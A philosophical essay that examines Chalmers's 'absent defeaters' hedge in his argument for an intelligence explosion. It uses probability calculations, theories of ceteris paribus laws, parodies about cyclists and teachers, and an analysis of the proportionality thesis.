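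### From the hedged claim to a forecast

Governments and companies that want to plan for superintelligence need to know how likely it is, whether or not there is a defeater. By the law of total probability, the chance of S is

P(S) = P(no D) × P(S given no D) + P(D) × P(S given D).

With the original figures, the probability of AI++ is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the chance of a defeater rises to 90%, the probability of AI++ falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. Two people can therefore be equally confident of Chalmers's hedged conclusion while one expects superintelligence and the other doesn't. With these figures, the probability of AI++ exceeds 50% only if the chance of a defeater is below about 43%.

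Chalmers accepts that people who believe there will be an intelligence explosion "need to make the case" that there will be no obstacles or defeaters, but he doesn't make that case in any detail himself. He says only that it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters", which is consistent with a 20% chance of defeaters or a 60% chance. The chance of AI++ would be 0.66 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

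Past frequencies are some help in estimating the chance of a war. As far as historians can tell, no war since about 1600 has killed a tenth of humanity within ten years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 33% chance of such a war in the next four centuries if the last four count as a single trial. If each year counts as a trial, the chance by 2410 is 49%. Ignoring all other defeaters, the chance of AI++ would be 0.57 or 0.46, so whether it is more likely than not depends on an arbitrary choice about how to count trials. Nuclear weapons also make the centuries before 1945 a poor guide to future wars.

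The chance of a defeater also depends on how soon AI++ would otherwise arrive. If it would otherwise arrive only at the end of the 384 years from 2026 to 2410, a yearly risk of one in 1,100 would add up to a 30% chance of a defeater, and a yearly risk of one in 170 to a 90% chance. But if AI++ would otherwise take fifty years, a yearly risk of one in 170 would add up to only about 25%, and the chance of AI++ would be a little over 0.6 instead of 0.17. Arguments that AI is advancing quickly therefore also imply that defeaters have less time to happen.

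Prinz also had a stranger argument for a high chance of catastrophe, which Chalmers discusses in his reply. It starts from Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilizations tend to reach superintelligence, they will probably run many simulations of people, so simulated people will far outnumber the rest, and we are probably simulated too. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we could build AI++ and threaten them. If there is a 90% chance that we are simulated, and the creators end nine in ten simulations that come close to AI++, the chance of a defeater is at least 81%.

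The argument is odd because the more likely superintelligence is in general, the less likely it is for us. Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but doubts Prinz's use of it. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once and leave them unattended, as scientists leave programs running overnight and collect the statistics afterwards. The inhabitants of an unwatched simulation are little danger to its creators, who could also take precautions against leaks. If the creators watched one simulation in a thousand and ended every one of those before AI++, this would raise the chance of a defeater by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows how superintelligent beings behave, so Chalmers's figure could be as wrong as Prinz's, but Prinz's argument requires creators who watch their simulations and fear the inhabitants.

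Chalmers responds to Prinz's more ordinary dangers, such as weapons and disease, by retreating to the limited conclusion. This is a fair defence of the hedged claim, because the objection doesn't lower the 80%. But it doesn't defend the forecast, since a reader who accepted everything Prinz said would expect no superintelligence.

Chalmers's practical advice doesn't require a confident forecast, though. In the same reply he says that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. His 1% is for one century, while the example allows almost four. Still, 0.17 is far above 0.01, so pessimism about defeaters is not by itself a reason to ignore the subject. The advice depends on the overall chance of a singularity. If a permanent defeater were certain, there would be nothing to prepare for, even if the chance of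 AI++ without defeaters were 80%.

### Hanson's complaint about weakness

Robin Hanson complains that the conclusion is too weak to matter because ordinary growth would lead to superintelligence anyway. His objection doesn't depend on the "absent defeaters" clause. Someone who agrees with him might give S a 97% chance, and S would then have a content of 0.03 even without the clause.

Chalmers's reply that Hanson ignores the time limit makes sense in these terms. A date rules out every history in which AI++ arrives later, so it lowers the claim's probability and raises its content. Someone who believes in long-run growth might give AI++ a 97% chance of arriving eventually but only a 59% chance by 2410. Adding the date would then raise the claim's content from 0.03 to 0.41.

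Hanson and Chalmers disagree about how much growth to expect by then. Hanson thinks human civilization may already have made a leap as large as the one from mouse to human, but that it took about 100,000 years. Chalmers objects that Hanson gives no argument for expecting another such leap within centuries. This objection is a little unfair, because Hanson does point to earlier accelerations. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people were foragers and about every thousand years when they were farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. Another acceleration of that size would bring the doubling time down to a few months.

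Two accelerations are not much evidence for a third. Even without one, an economy that doubles every fifteen years grows more than a hundred-million-fold in 400 years, but that doesn't mean it contains any single system far more intelligent than a human. Rich countries today have much larger economies than ancient Rome mostly because they have more people, machines and knowledge, not because each person is a better thinker. Hanson answers that the abilities of a whole civilization matter more than those of one system. He may be right about curing diseases, but Chalmers's conclusion is about artificial systems, so economic growth alone wouldn't make it true.

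Hanson's forecast also needs a hedge. He acknowledges that historical trends may not continue, and a large enough nuclear war would stop both economic growth and AI research.

### "Normally" and "by default"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strictly hedged law implies nothing about how common its exceptions are. "Absent disturbing factors, there are no clouds in the sky" might be true of a city where it is cloudy 300 days a year. Some philosophers find this odd and propose that people should make such claims only where the undisturbed case is normal, or at least fairly probable. Under this proposal, Chalmers's conclusion would mean that AI++ will normally arrive, or that it will arrive by default.

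Gerhard Schurz explains "normally" as a high objective probability. If birds can normally fly, then most birds can fly, and we can check this by counting. The count includes birds with broken wings, as exceptions. The count for AI++ would likewise include histories with defeaters, so the relevant figure in the example is 0.59, which is barely "most", and not 0.8. If the chance of a defeater were 90%, the figure would be 0.17 and the claim would be false, even though Chalmers's reasoning about intelligence would be the same.

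Schurz also argues that claims about what is normal are so often true in biology and the social sciences because living things and institutions have gone through a long process of selection, in which those that usually failed to function did not survive. This is why birds can normally fly and why governments normally try to keep their economies intact. Nothing comparable has happened with AI++, since there is no large population of civilizations from which selection has removed the ones that failed to build it.

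The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn explains normality in terms of what a person expects. One of his examples is Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law holds for carefully made springs handled with the usual care. In Spohn's theory, a person ranks possible worlds by how exceptional they are. The most normal worlds have rank 0, worlds with exceptional conditions have rank 1, and worlds with exceptions to those exceptions have rank 2. Someone who expects lasting peace might give rank 0 to worlds without a great war, rank 1 to worlds in which a war ends AI research, and rank 2 to worlds in which the survivors build AI++ anyway. For this person, AI++ will normally arrive if it arrives in every world of rank 0.

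For someone who expects a great war, worlds with a war have rank 0. Most of those worlds never get AI++, so it is false for this person that AI++ will normally arrive. Both people could accept that there will be AI++ absent defeaters, so this claim differs from the claim that AI++ will normally arrive. Spohn's approach doesn't guarantee that a claim has content either. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that it may be impossible to state the normal conditions, or to state them without already implying the law. If "normal conditions" are simply those in which AI++ arrives, the claim still contains a catch-all clause.

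Both accounts add the idea that defeaters are exceptional, which Chalmers doesn't assert. His claim that it is far from obvious that there will be defeaters is much weaker. It is far from obvious that a tossed coin will land heads, but heads is not improbable. Chalmers is also inclined to think that the most serious potential obstacles to a singularity are failures to use the relevant capacities, which defeaters cause, so he is unlikely to have chosen a phrase that meant defeaters could safely be ignored.

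"By default" can also describe a way of reasoning. People who are told only that an animal is a bird conclude that it can fly, then withdraw the conclusion if they learn that its wing is broken. Someone who reasoned this way about superintelligence would expect it until they learned of a defeater. This policy differs from Chalmers's because a defeater that nobody has heard of yet can still happen. In the example, someone who adopted it today would be wrong in 41 of 100 histories, or in 83 if the chance of a defeater were 90%.

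We will have only one result to check such a policy against. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks the true chance of AI++ is equally likely to be 0.59 or 0.17. If AI++ arrives in time, they should become about 78% confident in the higher figure, and if it doesn't, about 67% confident in the lower one. Either result would be some evidence about whether AI++ was to be expected, but wouldn't come close to settling the question.

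## Excusing a failure by an independent cause

A forecaster who can't list every defeater in advance could instead promise to explain a failure after it happens. If 2410 passes without AI++, the forecaster would have to name a cause for which there is evidence other than the absence of AI++. The proposal comes from philosophers who wanted to defend the hedged laws of psychology and economics without listing every exception.

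### Fodor's missing conditions

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that psychology typically can't explain the exceptions to its own laws, but a more basic science may. For example, thirsty people drink, other things being equal. If a thirsty man doesn't drink because a small stroke has affected his swallowing, a neurologist can explain the exception, even though "stroke" isn't a term of psychology.

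Fodor called the missing conditions completers. Striking a match doesn't guarantee a flame, but striking a dry match in air does. Dryness and air are completers because they guarantee a flame with the striking, but not without it. A bonfire is not a completer, since it would light the match whether or not anyone struck it. In the simplest version, a hedged law is true if there is a completer for every physical form its first condition can take.

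Stephen Schiffer objected that a mental state such as thirst may take very different physical forms, some of which probably have no completer. Fodor then allowed such gaps, provided that the same physical form has completers in many other laws about thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mott's 1992 counterexample, the supposed law that thirsty people eat salt. Probably no form of thirst has a completer that leads to eating salt, but thirst appears in many good laws about drinking, so Fodor's amended definition makes the salt law true.

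Fodor's definition would also be little help to investigators in 2410. Chips, energy and willing designers may be the completers for the step from AI+ to AI++, but the definition requires only that completers exist, so nobody would have to find out which one had been missing.

### A promise to explain each failure

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey set a stricter requirement in 1995, comparing a hedge to a cheque. Someone who states a hedged law promises that independent factors can explain every failure, and if nobody can keep that promise, the cheque "was no good to begin with". The speaker doesn't have to name the factors beforehand and has to give an explanation only when the law fails.

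On their account, a law of the form "other things being equal, A leads to B" is true, and not empty, if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are properties that can appear in genuine laws. This excludes contrived properties, such as "green until 2030 and blue afterwards", and perhaps any property that mentions a particular place or time.
2. Whenever A occurs, either B occurs too or something independent explains why it doesn't.
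3. There is at least one actual case in which either A and the law explain B, or something independent explains why B is missing.

To count as independent, the cause of a failure must also explain some other fact that neither follows logically from the failure nor is one of its effects. Suppose demand for bread rises, the price doesn't, and an economist blames a price control. Queues outside the bakeries are not independent evidence, because the low price causes them. But the control may also explain why a court fined a baker the year before. That fine has nothing to do with this year's price, so it would meet the condition.

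Under this rule, a forecaster could excuse the absence of AI++ by citing a nuclear war, because the war would also explain fallout in the polar ice. The excuse that the machines were secretly unwilling to build a successor would fail if the only evidence of their unwillingness was that they hadn't built one. The cause must also be large enough to explain the failure. Even a well-documented ten-year ban in the 2100s wouldn't explain why AI++ was still missing three centuries later.

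This is stricter than the bare clause, and it rules out the emptiest of the after-the-fact rescues that Popper condemned. But an explanation only has to exist, and Pietroski and Rey set no time limit for finding it. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and he suspected unseen matter near the sun. Astronomers looked for a planet there, but Newton's defenders still had no independent cause 56 years later, when Einstein explained the shift with a new theory of gravitation. A forecaster in 2410 could likewise say that the cause would turn up eventually. The search for a cause therefore needs its own deadline. If nobody had found an independent cause by 2460, for example, the prediction would count as false.

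### Conducting spheres and a kangaroo

Absurd laws also meet the three conditions, and a time limit doesn't solve this more serious problem. Earman and Roberts' example is "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A glass ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why. The same structure also explains how the glass behaves when heated, so the explanation is independent.

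Suppose a box holds 100 balls, of which 40 are metal and 60 are glass or rubber. The law that spherical bodies conduct electricity fails for the 60 glass or rubber balls, but each failure has an independent explanation. The opposite law, that spherical bodies don't conduct, passes just as easily. It fails for the 40 metal balls, but those failures also have an independent explanation, because the free electrons that let the balls conduct also explain why they are shiny.

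Gerhard Schurz's example is the law that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. Someone who tries this in Vienna will almost certainly see no kangaroo, but the failure has an independent explanation, which is that nearly all kangaroos live in Australia. That fact also explains why Australian drivers hit so many of them. James Woodward constructed a family of such laws, each of which gives a rate at which all charged particles accelerate. The rate can be 5 metres per second squared or 500, because whenever a particle accelerates at a different rate, the forces on it explain why.

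In all these cases, A has nothing to do with B. A box of 100 cubes made of the same materials would also contain 40 conductors. Pietroski and Rey require an explanation when B is missing, but don't require A to make a difference to whether B occurs. Earman and Roberts see no way to repair the account except by requiring A to be relevant to B. They suspect that nobody can define the right kind of relevance without already relying on the idea of a hedged law, which would make the repair circular.

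Schurz proved that laws of this kind are almost vacuous. They imply little more than that, whenever A occurs, something independently identifiable causes B to be present or absent. In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws*, he notes that a claim about what happens when other things are "right" concerns only some values of the other factors, whereas a claim about other things being equal concerns all of them. It is easy to find values that make the kangaroo law true, since a kangaroo could be standing to the person's right.

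The account is also too strict where chance is involved. Half the atoms in a sample of radioactive iodine-131 decay in about eight days, so after 80 days only about one in 1,000 is left. As far as physicists know, nothing explains why those particular atoms survived. The law that iodine-131 atoms decay within 80 days therefore fails Pietroski and Rey's test, even though it holds for about 99.9% of them, while the law about kangaroos passes. A forecaster would face the same problem if AI++ depended on a lucky discovery that nobody happened to make.

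The danger is that Chalmers's prediction might pass for the same reason as the law about kangaroos. Fallout in the ice would be evidence of a war, and the war might explain why there was no AI++. But neither the fallout nor the war would be evidence that AI+ leads to AI++ in peacetime.

### Cyclists and superteachers

A commenter on Massimo Pigliucci's post about Chalmers's talk made a similar point by joking that, if you draw the curve a certain way, racing cyclists will eventually pedal faster than sound, "absent defeaters of course".

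In 1893, Henri Desgrange cycled 35.3 kilometres in an hour, and in 2022 Filippo Ganna cycled 56.8. If speeds kept growing by the same percentage each year, cyclists would reach the speed of sound, about 1,235 kilometres per hour, around the year 2860. If they kept growing by the same number of kilometres per hour each year, it would take about 7,000 years.

When 2860 passes without a supersonic cyclist, a defender of the prediction can blame air resistance. The power needed to overcome it grows roughly with the cube of speed, so a rider would need about 10,000 times as much power as Ganna. Anyone can confirm air resistance in a wind tunnel, without a bicycle. Air resistance is therefore as good an independent excuse for the failed prediction about cyclists as a nuclear war would be for a failed prediction about AI++.

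Chalmers can answer this parody because his third premise relies on the idea that an AI+ system could design its own successor, not on extending a curve. A fast cyclist does nothing to make the next cyclist faster.

The other parody includes this loop. Chalmers reports that a teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested applying Good's reasoning to teaching. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones. They could do the same, leading to a "teaching explosion".

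Chalmers calls this one of the most interesting responses he has come across. He doubts that we could train a superteacher simply by extending ordinary methods. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he suggests that the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable.

History supports him on this. Plato began teaching Aristotle about 2,400 years ago, or roughly 95 generations of 25 years. If each generation had taught 10% better than the last, today's teachers would be more than 8,000 times as good as Plato. Better teaching has surely helped people learn, but nobody believes teachers have improved that much.

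The failed teaching explosion also has an independent excuse, because the limits of human memory explain why teachers don't improve without end and also why people forget telephone numbers. So the loop and an independent excuse aren't enough to make an explosion credible. The argument about AI also depends on gains in intelligence leading to gains in design ability, as the proportionality thesis claims.

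Chalmers notes that a defender could say designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. One plausible difference is that teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have, while engineers can give a machine more memory or a new structure. This is a reason to take the argument about AI more seriously than the parody, though it doesn't show how far the gains would go.

### When the excuse is diminishing returns

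Pietroski and Rey's rule also conflicts with Chalmers's definition of a defeater. Suppose investigators find that AI++ never arrived because each design improvement was harder to find than the last. The same difficulty might explain why human engineers had been getting less and less from their research long before AI+ existed. The absence of AI++ can't have caused that earlier decline, so the explanation is independent. The rule therefore excuses the failed forecast, even though diminishing returns aren't a defeater by Chalmers's definition.

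Chalmers couldn't accept diminishing returns as an excuse for a failed prediction, because he classifies them as a structural obstacle rather than a defeater. He argues against them on the grounds that small differences in the ability to design tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed.

Hidden reluctance produces the opposite disagreement, as the table shows.

| Why there is no AI++ by 2410 | Pietroski and Rey's rule | Chalmers's definition |
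|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war, which also left fallout in the ice | Excused | Excused |
| Diminishing returns, which also slowed human engineers | Excused | Premise false |
| Reluctance that had no effect except the missing successors | Not excused | Excused |

A forecaster could combine the two rules and accept only causes that are defeaters in Chalmers's sense and also explain something else. Only the war would then count as an excuse. In the example with 100 possible histories, 14 had neither a listed defeater nor AI++. Suppose diminishing returns caused the failure in nine of these, with independent evidence each time, and the other five have no independent explanation. Under Pietroski and Rey's rule alone, the prediction would be false in only those five histories, so its content would fall from 0.14 to 0.05. The combined rule would keep it at 0.14.

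To use the war as an excuse under the combined rule, the forecaster would have to show that people or machines had an ability that the war kept them from using. Showing only that the war happened and that research stopped wouldn't be enough.

### Hausman's conditions for an inexact law

Economists rely on hedged claims, so they need to know which ones deserve trust. Hausman (2023), in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, discusses the claim that people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water will also prefer tea to water. People sometimes violate it, for instance when their tastes change. Hausman holds that economists can still treat the claim as a law if the hedge picks out some condition under which it has no exceptions, even if they can't yet say exactly what that condition is.

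According to Hausman, the qualifier in "Other things being equal, all dogs have three heads" specifies no condition. He adds that the condition may include only factors that economists think are lawfully connected with the outcome. Otherwise the condition could be the outcome itself, and every hedged law would be true. He says a claim must be lawlike, reliable, refinable and excusable to be accepted as an inexact law.

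A claim is lawlike if it would be a law if true. "This book is a Bible" isn't lawlike, so it makes little sense to add "other things being equal" to it. Chalmers's conclusion isn't lawlike either, because it is a single prediction, but his claim that each generation of AI+ will design a better successor is.

To be reliable, a claim has to hold often enough for its users' purposes in some range of cases that matters to them. Hausman would check this by intervening to bring about the cause and seeing whether the effect follows. This check excludes the absurd laws that passed Pietroski and Rey's test, because moulding glass into a ball doesn't make it conduct electricity and turning your head doesn't make a kangaroo appear.

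A single trial can't show how reliable Chalmers's conclusion is. People could assess the claim about generations once there had been enough of them, but it would have to be extremely reliable to support his conclusion. A 90% success rate might be very good for a law in economics, but it would be too low here. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ends the line, the chance of completing all 49 is below 1%. For an 80% chance, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

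A claim is refinable if it becomes more reliable as people spell out its hedge. Suppose various developers build 50 generations of machines, and 35 of them, or 70%, produce a better successor. Chips run short in ten of the 50, and only one of those ten succeeds. Leaving out those ten raises the rate to 34 out of 40, or 85%. In another five, the machines openly refuse and none succeed, so leaving these out as well raises it to 34 out of 35, or 97%. Hausman warns that refinement is trivial if people may remove whatever failed, since leaving out all 15 failures would give a perfect record. AI++ has only one outcome, which people can only leave in or leave out, so the conclusion can't be refined in this way.

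Excusability, the condition closest to Pietroski and Rey's cheque, requires economists to know enough about disturbing causes to justify blaming one for a failure. Hausman's example is the low inflation in the United States after the Federal Reserve created huge amounts of money during and after the recession of 2008–9. He thinks economists should have been able to explain what kept inflation low instead of only saying that other things weren't equal. One possible cause is that banks held much of the new money as reserves at the Federal Reserve, which had begun to pay interest on them. Economists can check the size of those reserves without looking at prices, and they can study the effects of large reserves in other countries.

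The "absent defeaters" clause partly meets this condition, even for a single event. People know from history how wars and bans affect research, without needing to observe a second intelligence explosion, but they know much less about machines that decline to build successors.

It is also doubtful that Hausman's conditions make a vague hedge testable. Marqués (2004) argued in *El problema con las cláusulas ceteris paribus en economía* that an earlier version of Hausman's account doesn't explain how evidence could count for or against a law whose hedge nobody has fully specified. He also argued that Hausman's reasons for excusing economic laws after a failed prediction would excuse laws with no hedge equally well.

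Marqués traces the problem to a missing theory. The gas law says that the volume of a fixed amount of gas depends on its temperature and pressure, so a physicist studying the effect of temperature knows that only the pressure has to stay constant. Economists face many factors that may have a slight influence, and they have no clear way to separate these from factors that have none. AI researchers have no similar law for how intelligent a machine's successor will be. Investigators in 2410 might find good independent evidence of a regional war, a chip shortage and a fall in research spending, and still be unable to say whether any of them had kept AI++ from arriving.

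## Reading the clause as a claim about capacities

If people had measured along the way what each machine could build, investigators could compare a failure with a known ability instead of guessing the ability from the failure. Chalmers's definition suggests this approach, since a defeater keeps a system from using a capacity it has. Some philosophers understand hedged laws in general as claims about what things tend to do or can do.

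### Tendencies instead of exceptions

John Stuart Mill denied in 1836 that laws have exceptions. He held that the real law about heavy bodies is that they tend to fall, which is as true of a rising balloon as of a stone. Suppose a balloon and its load weigh 5,000 newtons and the air pushes them up with 5,500. The net upward force is only 500 newtons because the weight still pulls them down. In a passage that Hüttemann quotes, Mill wrote that when people see a law operating in ninety-nine cases and an exception in one, there are really two laws, and both may operate in all hundred.

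The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright calls such tendencies capacities and considers them more basic than regular patterns of events. In her view, patterns appear only where things with stable capacities are arranged in the right way and nothing disturbs them, as with the parts of a machine inside its casing. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, but whether a paper clip moves towards it depends on what else is acting on the clip.

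Hüttemann uses this idea to escape Lange's dilemma. He proposes replacing "all bodies of this kind behave in a certain way, if nothing interferes" with "all bodies of this kind are disposed to behave in that way". The new law has no exceptions to hedge against, because a body keeps its disposition even when something stops it from behaving that way.

His main example is the carbon monoxide molecule, which vibrates and rotates at once. Physicists calculate its energy levels by working out how a pure vibrator and a pure rotator would each behave, then combining the two using a law of quantum mechanics. The result matches what the molecule does, even though the two motions never occur separately in it and nobody can measure the energy levels of either one. The hidden dispositions therefore make a difference that physicists can calculate.

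Chalmers's claim that "every AI+ system is able to design something more intelligent than itself" fits this pattern. It needs no clause about defeaters, because machines could still have this ability if a war stopped them from using it. The clause becomes necessary only when Chalmers goes on to claim that machines will build more intelligent systems.

### Pointing at a mechanism

Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, keeps the hedge and gives it a definite meaning. He thinks it restricts a claim to cases in which a particular causal mechanism works. People can make the claim without knowing everything the mechanism needs.

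One of Strevens's examples is the claim that ravens are black, other things being equal. Suppose biologists find a population of grey ravens, see nothing else wrong with them and conclude that the claim is false. Decades later, they discover that a pollutant had blocked the development of black feathers. Strevens thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had never counted against the claim, because it was about ravens' natural colouring and its hedge already excluded the pollutant, even though no one knew about it yet.

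The claim about ravens could still have been false, even though this might seem to let Jones blame his slow mile on the date. Biologists might have found that healthy ravens are naturally grey and that the black ones they saw first had a rare disease.

Strevens also explains how someone can refer to a mechanism without understanding it. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt studied stars that repeatedly brighten and dim in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. She found that brighter stars took longer to complete a cycle, and conjectured that similar stars in our galaxy would follow the same rule. Nobody knew why the stars varied, but Leavitt could still refer to "whatever makes these stars vary" because she had the stars to point at.

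When Chalmers wrote his argument, no machine had designed a more intelligent successor, so he had no real example to cite. By 2026, AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones. People can now refer to a real process, but it still includes human engineers, and its limits may differ from those of a process without them.

### How the third premise follows

Chalmers moves from ability to action in the same way in several places. In his argument from brain emulation, for instance, he says that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain and that, absent defeaters, systems exercise their capacities. In his argument for the third premise, he repeats this step for each generation of AI.

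Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator. Let δ be the ratio of their intelligence, so that if AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 110, δ is 1.1. Each later machine in the series must be the work of the one before it and at least δ times as intelligent. With these figures, the argument runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁, which is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator.
2. A machine that is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator is able to build something 1.1 times as intelligent as anything its creator could build.
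3. AI₀ was able to build a machine that scores 110, so AI₁ is able to build one that scores 121.
4. Absent defeaters, systems exercise their capacities to create intelligent systems.
5. So, absent defeaters, there will be an AI₂ that scores at least 121.
6. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so absent defeaters there will eventually be AI++.

Steps 1 and 4 are true by definition. Step 2, the proportionality thesis, is the only step that makes a substantial claim about machines. Chalmers calls it the argument's most crucial assumption. In his 2012 reply, he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it, and suggested that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

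The six steps include no timescale. To justify "soon after", Chalmers must also assume that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains, so that they get through each step more quickly than people did.

Whether the gains keep pace also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If scores rise from 100 to 110 to 121, each gain is 10%. The base-10 logarithms of those scores rise from 2 to about 2.04 to about 2.08, so the percentage gains get smaller. On that scale, a hundredfold rise from 100 to 10,000 is a doubling, from 2 to 4. Chalmers accepts that the argument fails on some scales and asks for one that fits our intuitions about intelligence. A critic and a defender would have to agree on the scale before they looked at the results, or each could choose the one that suited them.

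Chalmers also allows restricting the thesis to machines of a certain type, because it may not hold for all possible systems. This is reasonable, but it gives a defender another way to avoid refutation. If language models stop improving at the seventh generation, the defender can say that the thesis was about some other type of machine. To prevent this, anyone who restricts the thesis has to name the type.

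### Steady, shrinking and barely growing gains

The table follows two lines of machines that start from a score of 100. In both, every machine builds the best successor it can.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 4 | 146 | 120 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 |

If each generation improves on the last by a constant factor δ, a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log δ generations. For gains of 10% (δ = 1.1), this is about 48.3, so the forty-ninth machine is the first to reach it. Gains of 5% would take 95 generations, and gains of 1% would take 463.

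With shrinking gains, the thesis fails when AI₁ builds its successor. AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, but the best system it can build is only 5% more intelligent than AI₁. Since δ is 1.1, that system doesn't count as an AI₂. The series of successors levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though no defeater is present.

Gains can also shrink without intelligence reaching a ceiling. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then rises without limit, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations. At one generation per second, that is nearly two trillion years. This case is compatible with the claim that there will be AI++ eventually, but not with Chalmers's "within decades".

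Chalmers expects gains to grow, if anything. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a relatively small difference in ability explains why one could design a computer and the other could design nothing important. This is one comparison at one level of intelligence, and Turing relied on the work of many other people. The thesis requires the relation to hold at each higher level, for 49 generations in the example.

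His fallback is that machines might become much faster and more numerous even if intelligence stops rising. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. In practice, that might matter as much as superintelligence. But Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence in his argument, so a forecaster who cited fast machines in 2410 as confirmation would have changed the prediction.

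### The hedge inside the word "capacity"

In *All Else Being Equal*, Lipton (1999) defends the view that some hedged laws describe dispositions, and then raises a problem for it. Calling a glass fragile means, roughly, that it would break if dropped, other things being equal, so a glass that lands on a pillow and survives is still fragile. But if nobody can say in which circumstances fragile things break, then "glass is fragile" is no clearer than "glass breaks when dropped, other things being equal", because the word "fragile" contains the same hedge. Lipton calls this problem "the Humean's revenge", after the followers of David Hume, who think that laws only describe patterns of events.

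Chalmers's word "capacity" has the same problem. His principle about when people use their capacities applies only in "reasonably favorable circumstances". If AI₇ tries hard to build AI₈ and fails, a defender can say that AI₇ had the capacity but its circumstances weren't favourable enough. But if favourable circumstances are just those in which AI₇ would succeed, then having the capacity means only that AI₇ would succeed in the circumstances in which it would succeed. That is true of every machine, so the proportionality thesis would lose its content along with the clause.

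*Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* contains a related argument that dispositions bring back the hedge they were meant to remove, especially if things can lose them. A long ban on AI research could cause such a loss. In its first years, the ban stops engineers from using their skills. After fifty years, those engineers have retired and nobody has replaced them. If governments then lift the ban and another thirty years pass without AI+, it is because people no longer have the capacity to build it. Chalmers defines defeaters as things that keep systems from manifesting their capacities, so it isn't clear that the clause covers those thirty years, even though the ban caused the delay.

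Hüttemann answers Lipton's objection by changing the condition under which a disposition shows itself. He requires the absence of all other factors, so he doesn't have to define which ones interfere. This works for a body moving through empty space, but an AI+ system with no electricity, chips or factories would build nothing, so Chalmers has to say which surroundings it may have.

Lipton himself answers that words like "fragile" get their meaning partly from examples and from what the world is like. People could talk about gold before they knew any chemistry because they had pieces of gold to refer to. Similarly, people have seen enough broken glasses to know what fragility is. Nobody has seen an AI+ system design its successor, so for now this answer helps Chalmers less.

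Chalmers could state the circumstances. "AI₁ is able to build AI₂ within two years, using at most a million chips and one gigawatt of power" is a claim about a capacity, and people could check it. If AI₁ had these resources and tried for two years without building AI₂, the claim would be false.

### When a shortage counts as inability

The question of circumstances is hardest to settle for resources, because Chalmers lets a shortage count either as a defeater or as a missing capacity. Ordinary language also treats unfavourable circumstances in both ways. We say that a pianist can still play the piano while theirs is being repaired, but not that a person can jump three metres into the air just because they could do it on the moon.

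Suppose building AI₁ takes 1% of the world's chips, each successor takes twice as many as the one before, and the supply of chips doesn't grow. AI₇ takes 64% of the supply. AI₈ would take 128%, so it can't be built, although AI₇ has drawn up a complete design for it. Everyone agrees on these facts.

A defender says that AI₇ was able to create AI₈ and only lacked the chips. The shortage is then a situational defeater and doesn't refute the third premise. A critic says that AI₇ wasn't able to create AI₈, because doing so required more chips than existed. On that view, AI₇ was more intelligent than AI₆ but didn't have a greater capacity to create intelligent systems, so the proportionality thesis is false. The same example works with electricity in place of chips.

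Strevens discusses a case from economics that suggests how to decide. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation brought lower unemployment, a relation known as the Phillips curve. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Strevens argues that the claim can't be saved by adding that it holds as long as people's expectations about inflation stay the same, because economists had meant to describe the actual postwar economy, in which high inflation easily changes those expectations. The claim was therefore false.

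By the same reasoning, a shortage should count against the third premise if the growth of AI itself produces it, and as a defeater if it comes from outside. The premise is false, for example, if AI₈ is impossible because each generation needs twice as many chips. A naval blockade is a defeater if it leaves the designers of AI₅ with 5% of the world's chips when AI₅ needs 16%.

This rule would reclassify some of what Chalmers calls situational defeaters. Feedback loops in nature often use up the resources they depend on, as yeast does when it eats all the sugar in a jar of grape juice. Some cases would still be hard to classify. If governments rationed electricity because data centres use so much of it, for example, the shortage would come partly from the growth of AI and partly from a political decision.

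### A tendency that never prevails

Earman and Roberts have a different objection to tendencies. When a tendency is present but not dominant, events may look nothing like what it would produce alone. Knowing that heavy bodies tend to fall doesn't tell anyone whether a particular balloon will rise or fall.

The tendency of intelligent machines to build better ones could be partly or fully offset. Suppose that better designers alone would make each generation 10% more intelligent than the last, but the growing difficulty of finding improvements takes away 8 percentage points. The net gain is then 2% per generation, and a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 233 generations instead of 49. If the growing difficulty takes away all 10 points, there is no progress. The tendency is equally strong in both cases, so evidence for the tendency alone can't support a prediction of AI++.

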